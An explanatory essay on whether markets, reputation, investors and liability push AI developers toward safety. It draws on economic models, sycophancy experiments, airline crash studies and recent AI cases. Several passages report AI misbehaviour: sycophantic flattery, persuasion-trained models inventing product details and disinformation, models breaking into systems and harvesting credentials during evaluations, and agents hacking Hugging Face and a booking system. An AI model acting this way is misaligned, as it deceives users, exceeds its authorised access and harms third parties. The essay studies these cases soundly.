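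A client does only the training that the provider hasn't already done. If the provider's training is worth 4 units to a client that wants 10, the client adds 6. If it is worth 12, the client adds nothing. Until the provider's contribution reaches 10, increasing it doesn't make the final product any safer, because every client cuts its own training by the same amount. The provider's work still saves money, since training the shared model once benefits every client.

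#### Why clients spend more than the industry would like

When a travel agency's chatbot makes fewer mistakes, the agency's costs fall and it can take bookings from other agencies. The agency counts those bookings as a gain, but for the industry they are partly a transfer between agencies. Agencies maximising their combined profits would therefore spend less on preventing mistakes than competing agencies do.

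In Tsoy's formulas, a single client's profit responds to its costs more strongly than the industry's profit does, by a factor of (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*), where *m* is the number of clients and *γ* runs from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. With five clients and *γ* at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If *β* is 1 and each client chooses 10 units of safety, the level that maximises the industry's profit is about 6.5 units.

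This is too much safety only from the firms' point of view. Tsoy also derives the level that maximises profits plus the value that consumers get from the product. In the same example that level is about 10.4, so the clients spend slightly too little. They spend too much only when there are many of them or their products are very similar. This measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. When Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix, the best level can rise or fall, because a firm with lower costs sells more and so has more opportunities for accidents.

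But more competition also means that each client sells less, so preventing errors is worth less to it. If *γ* stays at 0.5 and *β* at 1, increasing the number of clients from two to five cuts the level each one aims for by about 17 percent. So although competition makes clients spend more than they would if they could coordinate, adding competitors doesn't necessarily make each of them spend more.

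#### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider pays for all of its safety training but recovers through its fees only part of what the training saves its clients. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, and that doubling the benefit of its training to clients takes four times as much data. It would then use a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. For example, it might contribute 4 units of safety to each client when 8 would be best, and clients aiming for 10 would each add 6 instead of 2. Their products would be no less safe, but the clients would be paying separately for work the provider could have done once. The final products are less safe than would be best for the industry when the provider's best contribution is higher than the level clients would reach on their own.

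All the clients could gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, so the extra payment doesn't happen. Tsoy describes this as a collective action problem. It differs from the race between developers because it arises even when there is only one developer.

In an extension of the model where clients find it costly to switch providers, competition between providers lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. Having more clients increases safety investment, because a provider can then earn fees from more of them for the same training.

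Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so it can't be used to predict how customers would respond to a real alignment tax. Another assumption is that clients lose money when the AI misbehaves (*b* > 0), which is reasonable for a travel chatbot that gives bad legal advice. But if customers enjoy the misbehaviour, *b* could be zero or negative, and a firm would have no commercial reason to correct it.

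### Users who prefer flattery

The best-studied fault that customers enjoy is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them even when the users are wrong. People don't generally ask for it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey on what people want from AI, in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In experiments, however, people's ratings and choices differ from what they say they want.

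Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. They gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of conduct, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Some of the material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. Cheng and colleagues selected posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

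They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI in an eight-round live chat. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were about 25 percent more convinced that they were right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger.

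Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the live chat their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 percent higher. Many described it as "objective" or "honest". This weakens the argument that customers will drive out sycophancy because they value truth, since some of them believe they are already getting the truth. Part of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't a customer.

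Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to correct the problem. However, their experiments compared an AI that approved of the user's conduct with one that disapproved, so participants might simply have disliked disapproval. The experiments also recorded whether participants said they would come back, not whether they did.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI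 were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So there is some demand for candour that a company could try to serve, but in this experiment more people preferred the sycophantic AI.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day. Users of the sycophantic version kept reporting that it understood them. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with them. A developer that judges its product by how users feel after each conversation would see the benefit but miss this difference.

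Naveed and Fain created four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its standing instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, two versions were mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no special instructions. They ran standard tests on the versions, then had 200 people discuss political questions with them and 198 people use them for feedback on emails.

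When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic version. Yet people found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and trusted it less than the baseline. Here, a developer seems to lose user approval by making its model more accurate.

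On the other hand, the two sycophantic versions did no better with users than the baseline. If that is generally true, developers gain nothing by making an already agreeable model more sycophantic, and market pressure toward sycophancy would stop at roughly the present level. But each version had only about 50 users in each study, so the studies could easily have missed modest differences. The present level is also not reassuring, since the baseline agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7 percent of the time on one of the tests.

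### How OpenAI released and withdrew a flattering model

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how these preferences can get into a widely used product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using the product each week. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that not only praised users but also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety problem because it could affect mental health and risky behaviour.

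OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

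By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

This episode gives evidence for both sides of the argument about markets. Users' ratings helped create the fault and then helped it pass review. But OpenAI also watched users' reactions after the release, and it reversed a major update within days despite some embarrassment. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. The correction was quick partly because the fault was obvious. A model that was only slightly too agreeable would probably have remained in use, and Naveed and Fain's baseline results, from a newer OpenAI model, suggest that milder sycophancy did survive.

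### When the customer wants to persuade somebody else

Flattery at least affects the person who chose the product. But a company that buys an AI system to write advertisements may profit if the system misleads other people.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to win this kind of contest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages. Another AI model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's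 comments.

GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false or dangerous content. The table shows results for the second kind of training. The gain in win rate is how far above 50 percent the trained model scored against the same model before training.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
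| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in most cases, even though the models were told to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although there was nothing about silicone in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it raised the number of dead from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that, after training, both models used more populist language in the election messages and encouraged unsafe behaviour more on social media.

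The effect is easy to exaggerate. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 percent, but from a low base, and more than 95 percent of its posts still passed the check. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different kinds of training. The table also shows no consistent trade-off between honesty and success. Qwen became more deceptive in sales with almost no gain, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

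The audience was also simulated, but El and Zou had real people compare product descriptions from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. They preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, which suggests the training works on human buyers, at least for sales. But these people only chose between descriptions. They never received a watch case made of the wrong material, so they couldn't return it, complain or shop elsewhere next time. The experiment shows what customers reward before they find out that a claim is false, and in elections and on social media many people never find out.

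Vehicle emissions testing may be a closer historical comparison. Car owners want their cars to pass, but the pollution from a car that should have failed affects the whole neighbourhood. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Competition was associated with more leniency, which drivers valued even though it was illegal.

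In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder looked at what happened when a state tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed. It is hard to believe that so many owners had repaired their cars in time. More likely, inspectors were adjusting the results.

The comparison with AI is limited because a driver at a test centre wants little more than a certificate, while most AI customers also need the product to work. Bennett and colleagues also suggest that the problem is worse where rules restrict competition on price, because businesses then have to attract customers in other ways. The comparison fits best where customers want an AI system with weak safeguards, such as a swindler who needs help with a fraud. It also fits testing bodies that developers choose and pay. If developers can switch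 to a more lenient tester, competition between testers may weaken the safety mark that customers rely on.

### What would people pay?

The experiments on flattery measure approval, not willingness to pay. A person might rate an honest assistant lower and still pay more for it when the advice matters. Research so far on what people would pay for AI offers only indirect evidence on this.

Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, ran a choice experiment with 1,989 Americans. In such experiments, people respond to descriptions of products that differ in several features at once, and researchers use the responses to estimate how much each feature matters. Interest rose sharply when the service was free. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand, but the mode of communication, such as text, did not. The privacy finding suggests that consumers will consider a protection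 they can't see working when it protects them, but it doesn't show whether they would pay to protect strangers.

Another study, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), asked American adults how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average in March 2026 was $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. But the median was only $11.40, so half would have accepted that amount or less. A few people value chatbots very highly, and a developer might be able to sell them a safer product at a higher price. Developers have little room to add the cost of safety to the price a typical user pays.

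Businesses may well pay more, for the reasons in Tsoy's model, but Tsoy assumes that errors cost them money and doesn't measure how they choose between suppliers. A good test would offer business buyers models that differed in price, ability and independently measured accident rates. It would also need to separate accidents that hurt the buyer from those that hurt other people, since a company could pay a lot to avoid the first kind and nothing to avoid the second.

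## Do reputation and investors punish unsafe developers?

A company might drop an AI supplier whose system has harmed third parties, even if it would pay nothing to protect those people, because its own customers may hear about the harm and object. If enough buyers do this, the developer loses sales and so bears a larger share of the cost of the harm. Investors add to the penalty when they sell shares in a developer they expect to lose business.

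### How a bad name could make caution pay

A failure costs a developer sales only if people find out about it, trace it to the right company, and have another supplier to go to. Even then, the threat of lost sales makes a developer more careful only if it expects to lose more than caution would cost.

Suppose extra testing lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure by *q*. Let *k* be the chance that a failure becomes public, *r* the chance that buyers then blame the right company, and *L* the profit the company loses when they leave. Testing pays for itself if

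*q* × *k* × *r* × *L* > the yearly cost of testing.

In a hypothetical example, testing cuts the chance of failure from 6 percent to 1 percent, so *q* is 0.05. If *k* is 0.8, *r* is 0.75 and *L* is $500 million, testing saves the company an expected $15 million a year. The company would pay $10 million for the testing but not $20 million. If customers are locked into long contracts or have built their software around one model, *L* and the saving are both smaller.

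The sum also depends on buyers being able to learn from what they see. In this example, 94 out of 100 careless companies and 99 out of 100 careful ones get through the year without a serious failure. A buyer who can't inspect the testing and looks only at companies' failure records will hardly be able to tell them apart.

Buyers may also blame the whole industry. If the $500 million loss spreads evenly over four AI companies, the one at fault loses only $125 million, and its expected saving from testing falls to $3.75 million. The other three each lose as much for a failure they couldn't have prevented. The companies have good reason to want common standards, but each has less reason to improve its own testing.

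The incentive is weakest when harms are rare or late. Suppose testing reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, and the disaster would wipe out a company worth $10 billion. With *k* and *r* unchanged, testing saves the company an expected $6 million a year, no matter how much greater the damage to everyone else would be. Delay also weakens the incentive, because at a discount rate of 10 percent, a $15 million loss in ten years counts for less than $6 million today, and the managers who skipped the testing may have left by then.

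### What crashes cost airlines

Economists have looked for reputational penalties in air travel, where they ought to be easy to find because crashes and the airlines involved are widely publicized and passengers can often book with another airline. But in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of this research, Rose (1991) points out that travellers have difficulty telling how safe an airline is when they choose a flight.

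Insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, but an airline can't insure itself against losing passengers (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988, *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*). When its share price falls after a crash, this is therefore mostly because investors expect it to sell fewer tickets and pay higher premiums.

Borenstein and Zimmerman measured these falls across the industry. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes caused by pilot error from those that were not the airline's fault. Andrew Chalk studied aircraft manufacturers' shares after accidents partly caused by a fault in the aircraft. Rose gives the results in 1990 dollars.

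| Study | Accidents | Average fall in share value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | 62 fatal accidents with passengers aboard | 1.3% in one day, 1.5% in two | About $12 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney | 34 pilot-error crashes | 1.6% in one day, 2.3% in two | $22–31 million |
| Chalk | 19 accidents involving aircraft faults | About 4% in five days | $21 million |

In a crash that killed 100 people, a $12 million loss in share value would come to $120,000 per death. Borenstein and Zimmerman conclude that the fall in share value is statistically significant but quite small compared with the accident's total cost to society. Higher insurance premiums, rather than reputation, account for a third to a half of the loss that Mitchell and Maloney found.

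Passengers' reactions to airline accidents were weak or brief. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that accidents had virtually no effect on demand between 1960 and 1977, when the government still regulated fares and routes. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic over four months, mostly in the first two. That implies more than $100 million in lost revenue per accident, but the estimate is very imprecise and far exceeds the fall in share value. Competitors gained little, which is hard to explain if passengers were changing airlines. Rose doubts that most of these passengers would have stopped flying instead.

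The heaviest penalty followed the crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago in May 1979, which killed 273 people. The aircraft's maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent of its market value within four days. It lost another 10 percent when the US aviation regulator withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the fleet. Shares in other airlines that flew DC-10s fell 2.9 percent on the same announcement, while shares in airlines without them were unaffected. Investors evidently distinguished between companies, but they may have been reacting to the regulator more than to public opinion.

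A second DC-10 crash, at Sioux City in 1989, supports that reading. Early reports pointed to the design of the hydraulic system, but McDonnell Douglas shares moved with the rest of the market. Compared with before the crash, about one in three people booking in the first two weeks after it avoided DC-10 flights. Within eight weeks, the aircraft's share of bookings was within 10 percent of its old level.

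Rose shows why these studies can't establish whether reputation improved air safety. Even a very safe airline will sometimes have a crash, and if passengers already expect that, one accident gives them little reason to change their opinion. The threat of a severe penalty might also have kept airlines so careful that researchers never saw one suffer it. A weak reaction to a crash could therefore mean either that reputation worked very well or that passengers weren't paying attention.

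Scheraga and Ornstein's *Market forces and airline safety* found large movements in airline shares after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading by investors. It concluded that these losses don't directly motivate airlines to be safer. The economist Ian Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though economic theory suggests they should offer different levels of safety to different passengers.

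In an earlier study of 35 US airlines, Rose found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents the following year. An operating margin five percentage points higher went with about 5 percent fewer accidents and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. This may be because profitable airlines have more future income to lose, or because airlines short of cash can't afford maintenance and training. The link was strongest among small and mid-size airlines.

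### When a good name makes a recall worse

Car buyers regularly learn of defects through manufacturers' recalls. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that in American recalls, respected carmakers suffered a larger market penalty than less respected ones. This is consistent with the hypothesis that buyers react more strongly to a defect when they expected better of the carmaker. The paper also considered the opposite hypothesis, that respected carmakers would lose less because people are slow to revise a good opinion.

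This supports the case for reputation, since a company that has persuaded people it is careful has more to lose by being careless. But it also suggests that if buyers punish broken promises more than poor quality, a company can protect itself by promising less or keeping quiet about its defects.

Publicity can make that harder. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage influenced managers' decisions to recall products voluntarily, but only when the defects were severe. Good press ratings for a maker's products weakened the effect. Coverage made no difference to involuntary recalls, which suggests that it worked by changing managers' choices. An AI developer has at least as much discretion over what it discloses, because outsiders often can't see a model's faults until the company or an independent tester publishes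 them.

### Three AI cases

In late December 2025 Grok, xAI's AI system on the social network X, began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. According to the essay *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, Grok made more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children over 11 days.

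At first, xAI answered journalists with an automated message dismissing them as liars. After California's attorney general opened an investigation, the company introduced technical restrictions and limited image generation to paying subscribers. The essay treats this as proof that legal and financial pressure drives safety. The order of events fits a response to legal pressure, but it is weaker evidence that customers punished xAI. The users requesting the images were customers too, and charging for the tool could have brought in money. Image counts measure the harm Grok did and the demand for its images. Testing whether xAI's reputation suffered would require comparing its subscriptions and advertising before and after the scandal with those of its competitors.

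Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, began when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The department also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

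Here a buyer was punishing the developer for limiting how its product could be used. The contract at stake was worth $200 million, or about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The indirect cost could be larger. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases.

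Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent over those three months. Some businesses may have admired the company's stand, others may have avoided a supplier in conflict with the government, and many probably cared only about how well its models wrote code. Total revenue doesn't separate these reactions. Anthropic was able to refuse a large customer and keep growing quickly, but a company with fewer other buyers might not have been able to.

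In the third case, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

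Growth of 45 percent was slow by Anthropic's standards, but it isn't clear evidence of a reputational penalty. Mowshowitz offers other explanations: users disliked several of the company's models, its Fable model had problems over data retention, OpenAI released an impressive competitor, and business may be slower in summer. Customers might also have discounted the incidents because these happened during evaluations and affected somebody else's systems.

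### Do buyers or investors use safety ratings?

Buyers who can't judge a developer's safety themselves might be able to rely on a trusted rating. One prominent attempt at such a rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using US letter grades. Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

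The grades in four of the areas show how much the companies differ and where they all do badly.

| Area | Best grade | Worst grade | Companies graded F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | D- | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | F | 2 |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | 6 |

A buyer could use the index to choose a more open or better governed supplier. It would be less help to a buyer worried about catastrophe, because no company scored above D+ on existential safety and a buyer who left one developer would have to choose another with a poor grade.

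An overall grade also combines things that buyers may want to judge separately. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but the reviewers also criticised its "questionable military engagements" (Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). These included a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. A charity might consider this decisive, even if a company buying an assistant for its accounts department might ignore it.

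There are a few signs that ratings reach the people who spend money. eWeek, which writes for business readers, presented the grades as raising questions about "vendor governance and safety controls". Investment analysts also score AI companies' governance. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality", which the analysts expected to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the company published its prospectus. They asked who would control the company, including whether the founders would hold special shares and whether a trust set up to protect the company's mission would keep its status, and an investor can care about both questions without caring how often a model deceives its users.

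That is attention to governance and ratings, but it doesn't come close to showing that a grade won or lost anyone a contract. Public scrutiny also hasn't kept standards from slipping. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Companies would be less likely to do that if they expected buyers to notice and leave.

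### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to file a prospectus describing the risks to investors. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026 and had about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills. The length is weak evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety, because companies have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong and usually don't give a probability or estimated cost for each risk.

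*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that any safety controversy or incident, "actual or perceived", could seriously damage the business, regardless of fault or frequency. If that is right, customers will punish even a careful company for bad luck or a false rumour, as well as punishing negligence. Reputational damage is then a real threat but a weak incentive to invest in safety, because extra testing protects the company from only part of it.

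Losing customers would quickly hurt Anthropic. Mills reports that the company has made around $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can reduce their use at relatively short notice. That makes *L* in the earlier formula large. But the same commitments also make it expensive to delay a product, because the minimum payments are due whether or not Anthropic has a new model to sell.

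Anthropic's prospectus also describes how caution can hurt the company. Anthropic tells investors that the regulation it supports could slow its growth, and that regulators have used its disclosures to demand more of it than of "less transparent competitors". It also warns of "political backlash" over its positions on safety, a risk Stanciuc (2026) highlights in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. A developer that publishes its models' faults may therefore attract scrutiny that a secretive competitor escapes. This creates the same incentive to keep quiet that the car recalls suggested, with regulators and politicians adding to the penalty from buyers.

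Anthropic still disclosed several safety problems in its SEC filing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it described its safeguards as "incomplete" and said that people had already bypassed some of them. It also disclosed the break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow development only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. This position resembles that of a company in the 2019 paper that would cooperate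 if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to the rest of the public, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, and harm to other people matters to a shareholder only insofar as it reduces the value of the shares, so even a completely honest list of risks to investors can leave out most of an externality.

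### What a share price can tell us

The prospectus was a step toward Anthropic's first public sale of shares. Investors had already valued the company at nearly $1 trillion, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. SAN expected a sale to make Anthropic less dependent on large backers such as Google and Amazon.

Anthropic's prospectus warns of existential risks to humanity and of models breaking into other people's systems. Investors who pay a high price for the shares anyway might think these dangers are remote, or that Anthropic is better prepared for them than its competitors. They might also reason that a catastrophe would ruin their other investments too, so avoiding one company's shares would protect them very little. The share price alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply, or how much of the company's value comes from a reputation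 for safety rather than from selling a popular product in a fast-growing market.

Shareholders also have limited power to change the company's policy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has to balance shareholders' interests against responsible development of AI. Mowshowitz expects the founders to control it indefinitely through a special class of shares. They could then overrule impatient investors who want less safety spending, but also worried investors who oppose cutting it. Shareholders who disagree can sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing shares. But the company had $131 billion on hand even before the offering, so it is unlikely to need more soon unless its computing bills use up that money.

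Because Anthropic's shares trade daily, economists can apply the airline method to them. They could compare the shares with the rest of the market in the days after a safety failure, and check whether rival developers' shares rose or fell. A rise would suggest that investors expected customers to switch to rivals, while a fall would suggest that they blamed the whole industry or expected new rules. The DC-10 studies suggest that a shared fall may be hard to interpret, because investors could fear either losing customers or new regulation.

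## Do liability and insurance make developers pay for harm?

A court can order a careless developer to pay for harm even if no customers or investors leave. Because the person who sues doesn't have to be a customer, liability can cover harm to third parties that market pressure doesn't penalise. Its effect on a developer depends on how often victims win and how much they can collect.

### How damages enter a developer's decision

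A developer can treat the damages it expects to pay like any other cost. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 million of harm this year, and victims would recover all of it. The developer's expected damages for the year are then $5 million, so it has reason to spend up to that much on a fix.

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care, whereas negligence makes it pay only if it did not. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between these rules as a core dispute about AI agents.

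Strict liability makes a developer bear all the harm it causes. In the earlier worked example, such a developer spent 20 on safety, the socially best amount, which left 20 of expected harm. Negligence leads to the same spending if a court sets the standard of reasonable care at 20, because a developer that meets the standard pays only for safety, while one that falls short pays at least 40 in safety spending and expected damages.

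Only strict liability makes the developer pay for the 20 of expected harm that remains. Suppose the product earns 30 before safety spending and liability. Under negligence the developer spends 20 on safety, makes 10 and releases the product. Under strict liability it would lose 10, so it doesn't release it. If the product is worth only 30 to everyone combined, holding it back is right, because safety spending and harm total 40. But if users also get 15 of benefit that they don't pay for, strict liability blocks a product that is worth 45 and costs 40.

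Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence partly for this reason. Negligence takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others, and it is flexible enough for general-purpose models with many uses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written several proposals on AI liability, prefers strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, he argues that courts should treat building powerful systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. Porcaro (2026) makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever precautions a developer takes.

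The rules also have different effects when victims recover only part of their losses. Under strict liability, a developer's safety spending falls steadily as the share of losses it expects to pay falls. Under negligence, a developer can avoid all damages by meeting the standard, so it keeps spending 20 until that share drops below a quarter.

| Share of harm that victims recover | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
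|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 14 | 20 |
| 30% | 11 | 20 |
| 16% | 8 | 8 |

This advantage depends on a court knowing the right standard and being able to tell whether the developer met it. A court can check whether a company ran a well-known test before release, but it will find it much harder to decide whether the company should have spent another year researching how to control its models. A developer could therefore skip that research and still look careful. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the two main gaps in current American law are the need to prove negligence and the tight limit on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

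### Why victims often can't collect

A victim usually has to show that the AI system caused the harm. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The complaint says she cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero, but no court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). The lawyers may have to argue about both the medical cause of death and whether she would have stopped taking the drug anyway.

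Wan's parents know which system she used, but other victims may not know whose system harmed them. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. A small business with no security staff might never find out whom to sue.

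Other harms are too small for anyone to sue over. Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place has little reason to hire a lawyer. If one developer's agents cost ten million people $20 each, the developer might pay none of that $200 million.

Class actions can combine small claims, especially when the law fixes a sum for each one. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. American copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so the authors could claim without proving how much they had lost. The law generally sets no minimum for people who lose $20 to a faulty AI agent.

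Misuse raises the question of who should pay when several people could have prevented the harm. *Liability regimes for AI* (Erdil, 2024) uses the example of a school shooting, where a court could in principle hold the shooter, the gun shop or the manufacturer liable. A criminal who uses an AI system may be untraceable or have no money. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to screen customers and strengthen safeguards, but honest users then pay higher prices or lose access. If a court divides the damages among everyone involved, a developer that expects to pay a quarter of them has about a quarter of the incentive to prevent harm that it would have if it expected to pay them all.

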